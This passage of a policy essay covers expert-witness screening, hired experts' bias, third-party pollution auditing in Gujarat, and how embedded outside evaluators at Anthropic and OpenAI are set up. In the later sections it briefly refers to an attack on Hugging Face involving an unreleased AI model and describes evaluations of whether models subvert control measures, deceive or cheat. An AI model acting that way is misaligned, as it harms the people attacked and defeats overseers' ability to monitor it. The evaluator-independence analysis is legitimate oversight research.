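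Jurs and DeVito (2013), in *The Stricter Standard*, used the same sources and reached the opposite conclusion. In their analysis, removals from *Frye* states rose after federal courts adopted *Daubert* and fell once those states adopted it too. They argue that Cheng and Yoon miscounted some removals and treated states that had a similar test before 1993 the same as states that adopted one later.

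Even if Jurs and DeVito are right, removal rates show how defence lawyers expect judges to rule. A company would be as keen to reach a court that also excludes reliable experts as one that excludes only unreliable ones.

### Federal rulings after *Daubert*

For RAND's *Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases* (2001), Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill examined 399 federal district court opinions from 1980 to mid-1999. After *Daubert*, judges found more of the challenged evidence unreliable and excluded a larger share of it, but that share later fell. According to Badertscher's *Judges exclude expert testimony* (2002), Dixon and Gill inferred that both sides had begun to offer better experts.

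Another possible explanation is that lawyers challenged many more experts after *Daubert*, probably including stronger ones. Risinger (2000), in *Navigating Expert Reliability*, counted 17 non-criminal district court opinions that cited *Frye* in the six years before *Daubert*, and 584 non-criminal opinions on expert reliability in a similar period afterwards. Suppose lawyers first challenge the 100 weakest experts and judges exclude 60. If lawyers then challenge 300 and judges exclude 120, the success rate falls from 60% to 40%, even though experts overall have not improved.

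Dixon told Badertscher that it was unclear whether the stricter standards had improved matters in the courtroom, or even whether *Daubert* had caused those standards. The opinions show which experts judges rejected, but nobody independently checked whether those experts were wrong.

In criminal cases, *Daubert* seems to have changed little. *The Effects of Daubert on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (Groscup et al., 2002) studied 693 state and federal appeal decisions from 1988 to 1999 and found no significant change in how often courts admitted experts. Appeals are an unusual sample, though, since they leave out every case that nobody appealed.

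### Bite marks

Judges admitted some expert methods for years before scientists examined them closely. Forensic dentists, for example, compare bite marks on a victim's skin with a suspect's teeth. This can identify someone only if people's teeth differ enough and skin records the differences clearly.

In *People v. Marx* (1975), a California appeals court accepted bite-mark evidence without requiring it to pass the *Frye* test, partly because the trial judge could examine the casts and photographs. But a judge who sees that a suspect's teeth fit a mark still doesn't know how many other people's teeth would fit it.

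In 2009 the National Academy of Sciences reported that no scientific study had ever supported dentists' claim to identify attackers from bite marks, according to Lab Manager. In 2016 President Obama's science advisers went further, finding that examiners "cannot consistently agree on whether an injury is a human bitemark", as quoted in The Intercept's *White House Report Concludes That Bite Mark Analysis Is Junk Science* (2016). They also advised against spending much money on trying to validate the method, according to the Federalist Society's *White House Science Squad Blasts Forensics*.

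The government's standards institute, NIST, then considered more than 400 sources. Its review, which it finalised with only minor changes (NIST, 2023), found no adequate support for the claims that everyone's front teeth are distinctive, that skin records their pattern accurately, or that dentists can reliably interpret bite marks.

According to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, the 2016 advisers accepted fingerprint comparison as a valid method but wanted jurors to hear that its rate of false matches could be as high as 1 in 18.

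Fisher (2017), who is retired from the Los Angeles County Sheriff's crime laboratory, argues in *A new challenge for expert witnesses relying on subjective information* that an expert's opinion can help a court even without statistics. That may be true of some methods, but bite-mark analysis shows why methods have to be tested to find out which ones.

Two judges, Jed Rakoff and Goodwin Liu, reviewed how courts had responded to such findings, and *Science, evidence, law, and justice* calls their assessment "grim". Scientists have responded more quickly. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* reports that there is now much more good research on the accuracy of forensic methods, and credits the 2009 report with prompting it.

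### Psychological tests that nobody challenges

Bite-mark comparison might be an unusually bad example, but *Psychological Assessments in Legal Contexts* (Neal, Slobogin and colleagues, 2019) covers a whole field. It lists 364 tests that psychologists reported using in legal cases. About 90% had undergone some empirical testing, but only about 40% had generally favourable reviews in authorities such as the *Mental Measurements Yearbook*.

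The team then looked for 30 of the tests in court records and found 372 cases. Lawyers objected in 19 of these, or 5.1%, and judges excluded the evidence in six. Lawyers almost never challenged the most doubtful tests. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Verdict Is In* (2020), Tess Neal concluded that courts do not seem "calibrated to the strength of the psychological-assessment evidence".

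Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30% of the 372 cases involved an unsound test. Even if all six exclusions were correct, the judges' control score would have been only

6 / 112 − 0 ≈ 5 percentage points

### Why weak methods stay in court

Judges seldom exclude an expert when neither side objects, so exclusion depends heavily on lawyers. In the study Kovera described, nearly all the lawyers said they would challenge the expert, but they only had to say so on paper, while a real challenge costs money and may require another expert. The rules can also discourage challenges. California does not apply its version of *Frye* to medical opinions, and in *Junk science in the courtroom*, Fiore (2026) advises injury lawyers that the "junk science" criticism often works better in cross-examination than in a motion to exclude.

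When lawyers do object, judges can leave it to someone else to assess the evidence. The State Appellate Defender Office's *Study Finds Courts Failing to Filter out 'Junk Science'* (2020) reports that challenges to psychological tests often failed because trial judges left the tests' weaknesses for the jury to weigh, or because appeals courts deferred to trial judges. If jurors assume that the judge has already checked the evidence, as Chorn and Kovera suggest, they may reach a verdict without anyone having examined it properly.

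Precedent can preserve an early mistake. An interviewee in *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science* describes *Johnson v. Commonwealth*, a Kentucky murder case in which the defence wanted a hearing on whether experts could reliably compare hairs under a microscope. The trial judge refused, and the state's supreme court agreed, because courts had admitted such evidence for many years without a challenge. Those earlier decisions no more showed that the method was reliable than the agreement of his followers shows that Goldman's guru is right.

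The same rule also produces different results for different parties. Risinger found that civil defendants won most of their challenges to plaintiffs' experts, while criminal defendants almost always lost their challenges to prosecution experts. When prosecutors challenged defense experts, they usually won.

Money probably explains part of this. A company that gets the plaintiff's main expert excluded will often win without a trial, so it has good reason to pay for a thorough challenge. Many criminal defendants cannot afford one. *The Role of Ideology in Judicial Evaluations of Experts* compared rulings on the same plaintiffs' experts across a series of lawsuits and found that a judge's ideology also affected whether an expert was excluded.

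Finally, the members of a field can vouch for their own methods. They write for one another's journals, run the societies that certify them and then tell the court that specialists accept those methods. *The EFPA Test-Review Model* reports that forensic psychologists and psychiatrists maintained for decades, among themselves and in their professional societies, that the accuracy of their clinical judgement was not something to test.

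*Daubert* was supposed to make judges look beyond whether a method is generally accepted in its field. But Cheng and Yoon cite RAND's study and Gatowski's survey of state judges as evidence that judges still rely heavily on general acceptance, perhaps because they find error rates and falsifiability harder to understand. This would help explain why the choice of admissibility test seems to matter so little. General acceptance is also a poor substitute for checking the science, since Neal and colleagues found that it was only weakly related to the technical quality of psychological tests.

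### The experts who never appear

Defenders of screening can reply that studies of rulings miss its main benefit. A lawyer who expects the judge to reject a weak expert will hire a better one, and court records won't show the change.

This effect could be large. Suppose that lawyers would like to call 700 sound experts and 300 unsound ones. Fear of exclusion leads them to drop 50 of the sound experts and 200 of the unsound. Judges then exclude 10% of the rest, whether sound or not. A study of the rulings would give the judges a control score of zero, but the system as a whole has kept out 210 of the 300 unsound experts and 115 of the 700 sound ones:

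70% − 16% = 54 percentage points

Some evidence suggests that admissibility rules deter unreliable experts. The fall in exclusions that Dixon and Gill observed is consistent with this. A letter published by New Jersey Courts (2015) quotes a study of Delaware, which adopted *Daubert* in 1999, as finding that the change had brought higher-quality experts. That study drew partly on interviews with 20 lawyers and 13 judges, who may not have known which experts had stayed away. In psychology, according to *The EFPA Test-Review Model*, hostile questioning in court pushed some clinicians to develop tools based on data. But this began before *Daubert*, and the pressure came from embarrassment under cross-examination, not from admissibility rules.

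But the rules deter lawyers from using weak experts only if there is a real risk that a judge will exclude them. They probably work in civil cases, where companies often challenge experts and usually win. Prosecutors who used bite-mark experts faced much less risk. Some weak experts may also end up in other courts. Victor Schwartz of the American Tort Reform Association, a business-backed group that favours strict screening, complained to Badertscher that plaintiffs were taking their cases to state courts with looser standards.

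### The 2023 amendment

According to *Rule 702 A Circuit by Circuit Guide* (2024), the committee behind the December 2023 amendment to Rule 702 thought federal judges had been far too lenient. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) says that applying the rule now requires judges to become "conversant with the science at issue".

Researchers can compare rulings from before and after the change. Sundararaman found that judges excluded 24% of challenged testimony in nearly 1,300 decisions, mostly in patent cases, from 2015 to 2020, which could serve as a baseline. A study would need about 850 decisions from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%.

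But a higher exclusion rate could mean that judges were rejecting more experts who were reliable, and an unchanged rate could hide an improvement if lawyers had stopped offering weak ones. Researchers would also need independent scientists to assess the testimony, including testimony that nobody challenged, without knowing how the judge had ruled.

### What to expect from a register of AI auditors

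If California's auditor register works like the courts, who has the evidence and motive to challenge an auditor will matter more than how the register's criteria are worded. Since the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company, few other people will know enough to complain about a lenient auditor, and the developer will have no reason to. A developer with a strict auditor has a motive to complain, as well as the report and the money for good lawyers. Complaints could therefore fall mainly on the auditors that lay people would most want to keep.

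The first methods the state approves may also be hard to remove later, even if better evidence counts against them. The state could reduce this risk by making approvals expire and requiring new evidence of accuracy for renewal. If it accepted common use by other auditors as evidence, auditors would in effect be approving their own methods.

Researchers could check this more directly by giving auditors sets of company records with planted failures and counting how many they find. They would need to test both registered auditors and unsuccessful applicants. If 80% of the registered auditors and 50% of the unsuccessful applicants passed, researchers would need about 40 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. California may not have that many auditors, in which case each could examine several sets of records.

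The state should also invite applicants who withdrew before a decision. If they did much worse than registered auditors, the register would be deterring weak auditors even if the agency had rejected hardly anyone. Publishing who made each complaint and what happened to it would also help outsiders see whether developers were using the process to get rid of their critics.

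## Do experts lean towards those who hire them?

Admissibility rules mostly concern methods, but two experts who use the same accepted method can still reach different results. If the difference depends on who hired them, screening their methods will not remove it. Psychologists use the term *adversarial allegiance* for experts' tendency to reach conclusions that favour the side that hired them.

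Lawyers look for experts who already agree with them, so finding that experts usually agree with the lawyers who call them doesn't show that being hired sways their opinions. To test that, researchers have to assign experts to sides at random.

### The same offenders scored for opposite sides

For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) deceived 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to test whether experts favour the side that hires them. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered free training in two tests for assessing sex offenders and, three weeks later, paid work at $100 a file. When the experts returned, a lawyer spoke to them for 15 minutes, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. They then scored the same files from old cases. Only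 four guessed that the job was not real.

One of the tests, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), gives a total score of up to 40 for traits such as lack of remorse. An offender who scores 30 or more is usually considered dangerous. On each of the three main files, experts who believed they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who believed they were working for the defense. The same offender could therefore get 31 from a prosecution expert and 28 from a defense expert.

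The largest difference between prosecution and defence experts was 0.85 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much scores varied among experts on the same side. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the two sides did not differ.

The researchers also compared every possible pair of opposing experts. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. Comparing 29% with 3% probably exaggerates the effect of allegiance. If three points equal 0.85 standard deviations, one standard deviation is about 3.5 points, so experts on the same side must also have disagreed a good deal. With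 that much disagreement and no allegiance, about 12% of pairs would show such a gap, so the increase to 29% is still large.

The other test, the Static-99R, relies more on recorded facts such as age and past convictions, and it showed the same pattern more weakly. An evaluator who counts how often an AI model completes an attack probably has less room to favour whoever hired them than one who judges whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

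Murrie said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that most people in the field try to be objective, and that not every expert in the study showed the bias. Those who did could not easily have known it. When the researchers sent participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable, public employees named private practitioners, and older experts named younger ones. An evaluator's sincere claim to be impartial is therefore very weak evidence that they are.

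The experiment may understate the problem, since a short talk and a few hundred dollars are much weaker pressures than years of work for the same client. But these experts knew they would not be cross-examined that day, and the prospect of cross-examination might have made them more careful.

### Saxophones and the people who choose them

In 1985 the legal historian John Langbein wrote that American trial lawyers called expert witnesses "saxophones", because the lawyer plays the tune. Lawyers also choose which experts to hire. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013) distinguishes outliers, whose unusual views happen to suit the client, from hired guns and from experts who unconsciously want to be good team members. An outlier may be completely sincere and would give the same opinion to anyone.

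How each side selects its experts could matter more than allegiance. Suppose that experts' PCL-R scores for one offender vary with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and that no expert leans towards a client. If each side consults five experts and calls only the most favourable, the prosecution's expert will on average score the offender about 4 points above the typical expert, and the defence's about 4 points below. The jury will then see two honest experts about 8 points apart, whereas allegiance produced a gap of 3 points in the experiment.

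Experts also choose their clients. For *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) asked 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty whose requests they would accept in capital cases.

| Whose requests they would accept | Psychologists | Average support for the death penalty (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution, defence and court | 140 | 3.3 |
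| Defence only, or defence and court | 18 | 2.0 |
| Court only | 6 | 3.2 |
| Nobody | 42 | 2.7 |

The defence could choose from 158 people, of whom 140 would also work for the prosecution and 18 would not. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. The average attitudes of the two sides' pools differ by only about 0.15 points on the nine-point scale. Such a small difference would hardly matter if lawyers chose at random, but a defence lawyer who wants a committed opponent of the death penalty can look for one among the 18.

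The 42 experts who refused everyone supported the death penalty less, on average, than those who would accept any request, so their refusal leaves a pool more supportive of it. The pool of AI evaluators could shift in the same way if the people most worried about a developer refused to work with it.

### When the lean is harder to find

Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous case of suspected child abuse. They learned by letter whether they were working for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, and then rated how credible the allegation was.

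Participants working for the defence gave an average rating of about 20 out of 100, compared with 27 for those working for the victim's side and 28 for those working for the court. These differences narrowly missed statistical significance. The groups did differ significantly in which evidence they considered most important, and those working for the defence chose more items that cast doubt on the allegation. More than half of the participants were still studying, so they may not behave like experienced witnesses.

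Otzipka and Volbert also asked half of the participants to use a method from intelligence analysis, in which they listed the evidence and marked whether each item fitted each of three explanations. The method had no significant effect on their ratings or on the evidence they chose. Two earlier teams had tried similar ways to make people consider alternatives, also with little success. One of those teams failed to produce allegiance in the first place, although it used the same letters as the team that had produced it.

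Experts may lean most towards those who hire them when the evidence is ambiguous. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises a study of how experts judged police interviews with a child. Despite its title, the researchers concluded that allegiance is more likely when the evidence is *not* blatantly flawed. A hired evaluator might therefore report an obvious disaster honestly but still favour whoever hired them on a close decision, where a lay principal most needs help.

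### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In court, an opponent can challenge an expert who favours the side that hired them. Auditors usually have no opponent to challenge their findings, and the company they examine often hires and pays them. The best evidence on how this arrangement affects audits comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

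Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution control board. Each factory chose its own auditor, then negotiated and paid the fee. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the factory's air and water emissions.

The rules contained many safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific degrees and a new certificate every two years. No team could audit more than 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The board could remove auditors who filed false reports.

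These safeguards did not work. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for one air pollutant, and 73% of their readings fell just below it. When independent engineers measured the same factories, 59% exceeded the limit.

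The researchers and the board tested a new system on 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed under the old rules, and the rest got four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits were called *back-checks*.
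4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the trial, the engineers also visited factories still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the two systems. The first two rows below come from the researchers' estimates for all pollutants together. The last row assumes auditors never reported a violation by mistake, so the true shares may be lower.

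| Pollution readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported, at most | 35% | 86% |

So a board that punished every reported violation would have missed about two-thirds of violations under the old system and as few as one in seven under the new one. Duflo and colleagues estimate that false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. But for the air pollutant mentioned above, auditors under the new system still placed 39% of readings just below the limit, where the engineers found only 14%.

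Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Factories responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*), mostly through cleaner water. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group raised the 0.21 estimate, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limited the influence of the highest readings. The share of readings within the pollution limit hardly changed. Only the worst polluters cleaned up, and the board reserved its toughest penalties for factories far above the limit, so more accurate reports changed behaviour where somebody was likely to act on them.

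Gujarat adopted a version of the new system in January 2015, and software now assigns auditors at random across the state. 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported the trial, also lists a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors among the reforms, but not pay for accuracy. India's national audit rules of 2025 also allow random assignment, although Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that auditors will also need to be paid from a common pool and face strong penalties for false reports.

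California's new rules for AI auditors, by contrast, resemble Gujarat's old ones, because the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

### Rating agencies and financial auditors

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay, and the largest ones charge the borrowers. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged companies for rating their bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in a 2012 study. Moody's ratings were higher on average until 1974, when Standard & Poor's also began charging companies. Standard & Poor's ratings then rose, and the difference disappeared.

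Duflo and colleagues cite a more recent comparison between a rating agency paid by borrowers and one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the borrower-paid agency probably had more business to lose.

Financial auditors showed a similar lean in an experiment that Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described in 2002. The 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounts, and were on average 30% more likely to approve the accounts if they imagined the company had hired them than if they imagined working for an outside investor. Nobody was paying them for a favourable answer, so real clients may have more influence.

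Reforms have changed who oversees these professions more than who pays them. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the main rating agencies to charge borrowers upfront, so that they would earn something even if a borrower disliked the rating. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services that auditors and rating agencies could sell to the companies they assess. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

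Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which can inspect auditors' work. Some countries refused to let its inspectors in, so Phillip Lamoreaux was able to compare auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't in a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways too, but the result fits the evidence from Gujarat and suggests that auditors do better work when somebody might check it, even if their clients still pay them.

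### Blinded and court-appointed experts

Courts have two main ways to reduce clients' influence on experts. They can hide the client's identity from the expert, as Robertson proposed, or the judge can appoint the expert. Researchers have mostly tested how jurors react to these experts rather than whether the experts are more accurate.

*The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (Robertson and Yokum, 2012) reports an experiment in which 275 mock jurors watched a video of a staged medical malpractice trial with an expert on each side. The researchers had written negligent care into the case, but only 46% of jurors found the doctor negligent when neither expert was blinded. A blinded expert roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that called that expert. Doubling the odds would raise the 46% to about 63% if the plaintiff's expert were blinded, and halving them would lower it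 to about 30% if the doctor's expert were.

Blinding made jurors trust an expert more whether or not the expert was right. They were therefore more likely to reach the right verdict when the patient's expert was blinded, and less likely when the doctor's was. Blinding would improve verdicts only if blinded experts were right more often, or if lawyers with weak cases could not find a blinded expert to support them.

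In a follow-up, *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses*, juries that deliberated also found blinded experts more credible. In a criminal case, a blinded expert helped the defence but did not similarly help the prosecution.

Langbein preferred the German civil courts. Timmerbeil, comparing them with American courts, explains that German judges question the witnesses and that court experts play an important role. In *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts* (1991), Brekke, Enko and colleagues had 686 registered voters watch a re-enacted rape trial. The voters gave the court's expert no more weight than experts called by the parties. This is evidence against a common objection to court experts, that jurors would believe anyone the judge had chosen.

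However, when testimony came from the court's expert, jurors who deliberated were less affected by whether the researchers had made it balanced or one-sided. If jurors pay less attention to that difference when an expert seems neutral, a slanted court expert could be harder to resist than a party's expert, even though jurors do not trust court experts more in general.

### Which remedies need a back-check

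The package tested in Gujarat is the only one of these remedies with a measured effect on how often hired specialists told the truth. The researchers introduced all its parts together except accuracy pay, so they could not measure each one separately. The effect of accuracy pay can be partly separated because it started a year later. Readings under the new system then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, which suggests that the pay helped.

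Random assignment stops a factory from choosing a lenient auditor, and central payment stops it from withholding the fee. Neither measure requires anyone to know the true level of pollution. But without back-checks, an auditor with a guaranteed fee could still invent readings or take a bribe from the factory.

Accuracy pay cannot exist without back-checks, and it was probably too small to work alone. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the measurements properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not doing them. The difference between the highest and lowest pay was only

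52,500 − 35,000 = 17,500 rupees

An auditor who cared only about that year's income would have done better to invent the readings and accept the lowest pay. Most did not, perhaps because they feared the board would use the back-checks to exclude them from future work.

A regulator can identify most bad auditors by repeating only a sample of their tests. Suppose that a bad auditor falsely passes 29% of readings, about the rate under the old system, and a better one passes 5.4%, about the rate under the new one. If the regulator back-checks 20 readings from each auditor and removes anyone with three or more false passes, it will remove about 96% of the bad auditors and 9% of the better ones.

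Blinding experts to who hired them can prevent allegiance without a back-check, because they don't know which client to favour. But neither blinding nor court appointment makes experts more careful.

The engineers in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so their visits could expose invented readings but not a flawed procedure, which would have given both groups the same wrong number. To find that kind of error in AI tests, a regulator would have to secretly include some models whose dangerous abilities it already knows.

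## How independent AI evaluators are in practice

In 2026 AI companies chose their own outside evaluators, as Gujarat's factories had once chosen their auditors. But METR and Transluce, two nonprofits that test AI models, took no payment for their work inside the companies, so a fee can't explain any leniency. They still needed the companies' permission to see anything, and their staff belong to the same small field as the people whose work they examine.

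### What the companies promised

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as its employees. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Less than a week later, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) also cited posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft in favour of embedding outsiders.

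The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. In it, the six companies voluntarily pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

The term "independent evaluator" covers very different arrangements. Anthropic is working with METR, with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and with Accenture, a large consulting firm. OpenAI has presented four pilot projects as its way of keeping the same promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, finds that plausible in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but adds that the pilots do not meet Altman's much stronger pledge of 12 September.

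### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms appear in a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

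Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing resident examiners in the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but bank examiners answer to a regulator with legal power over the bank, whereas METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation.

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face is in early talks to become another of Anthropic's evaluators.

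### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them under control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data, test results, monitoring records and some researchers |
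| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal workings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |

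Apollo has the most working time that either side has announced, with six people for four months. If they all work full time, that is about 100 weeks of work, compared with less than four for the three investigators who spent six days on the Hugging Face attack. Transluce has six weeks from early December and hopes to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring.

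Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. A minister should probably treat Goodfire's reports as advice a consultant wrote for a client, even when they are published.

Transluce has published the fullest account of its terms. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI pays for computing power and equipment but does not pay Transluce or its staff. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and the final report will list the requests OpenAI refused.

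Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will test at least one. If Transluce found such a model preparing an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which also involved an unreleased model, it could tell OpenAI's directors but not the public.

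Under an unusual rule, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If the records do not show this and OpenAI will not confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot tell readers that the system was switched off.

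OpenAI is not allowed to ask Apollo for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also describe the conditions it worked under, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". This helps lay readers, who may be unable to assess missing evidence but can understand a warning that important evidence is missing.

When Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also contact the committee directly, and the committee will receive the full, unredacted report.

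The committee comes closest to being a neutral judge in this arrangement, but it isn't very independent of the company. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of OpenAI's for-profit company. One of the other two, Paul Christiano, is married to one of the Hugging Face investigators.

### The argument over employee-like access

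Transluce warns that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff. None can read Slack, the messaging system where employees discuss their work. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them.

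These limits matter because outside evaluators who can see only what they request will tend to miss whatever they don't know to ask for. METR's investigators learned only on their third visit that "PHASEONE" was an agent, which an engineer might have told them on the first day.

Apollo Research had explained in September why it wanted more. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that evaluators used to see only the final form of a model, shortly before release, and that such testing could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack because that behaviour arose much earlier. Some of the worst risks also come from how a company uses a model internally and responds to warning signs, so testing the model alone will not reveal them.

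Apollo then accepted a pilot that it says falls short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Alex Meinke, its head of research, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale think Apollo may be unable to reach a definite answer.

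An evaluator offered poor terms can decline and learn nothing, or accept and let the company say that an outsider has looked. Apollo has so far accepted such terms and then complained about them publicly. That is a good sign for its independence, although nobody yet knows whether OpenAI will invite it back.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and request official statements about things they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the evaluators had deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

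No law or regulator has set a standard, but the Forum had published one, along with its letter, by the time OpenAI signed the agreements. OpenAI could have adopted them or explained why it would not.

Evaluators also rely on employees who know where a company's records are. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack until OpenAI fired him and two others who worked on safety. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. His firing shows that a company can remove an evaluator's most useful contact without acting against the evaluator, though it does not show that OpenAI was punishing him for helping outsiders. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

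### The Forum's conditions

More than 100 people have signed the Forum's letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio. OpenAI's pilots meet some of the letter's conditions and clearly miss others.

| The letter asks for | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Four evaluators with different tasks |
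| Direct contact with the company's board | Transluce can write to a board committee and gives it the full report |
| The access of a highly privileged employee | Selected models, records and people |
| Candid one-to-one talks with relevant staff | Apollo needs OpenAI's involvement to talk to anyone not on its approved list |
| Temporary redactions to protect specific interests, such as privacy and security | Transluce may have to remove any non-public information |

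The letter also asks for protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that will continue after an unflattering report. METR probably has this financial security already. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The roughly $400,000 of free model use it accepted from OpenAI is about half a percent of that. METR could afford to lose any company's help with its costs, but it could not use money to replace access to that company's records.

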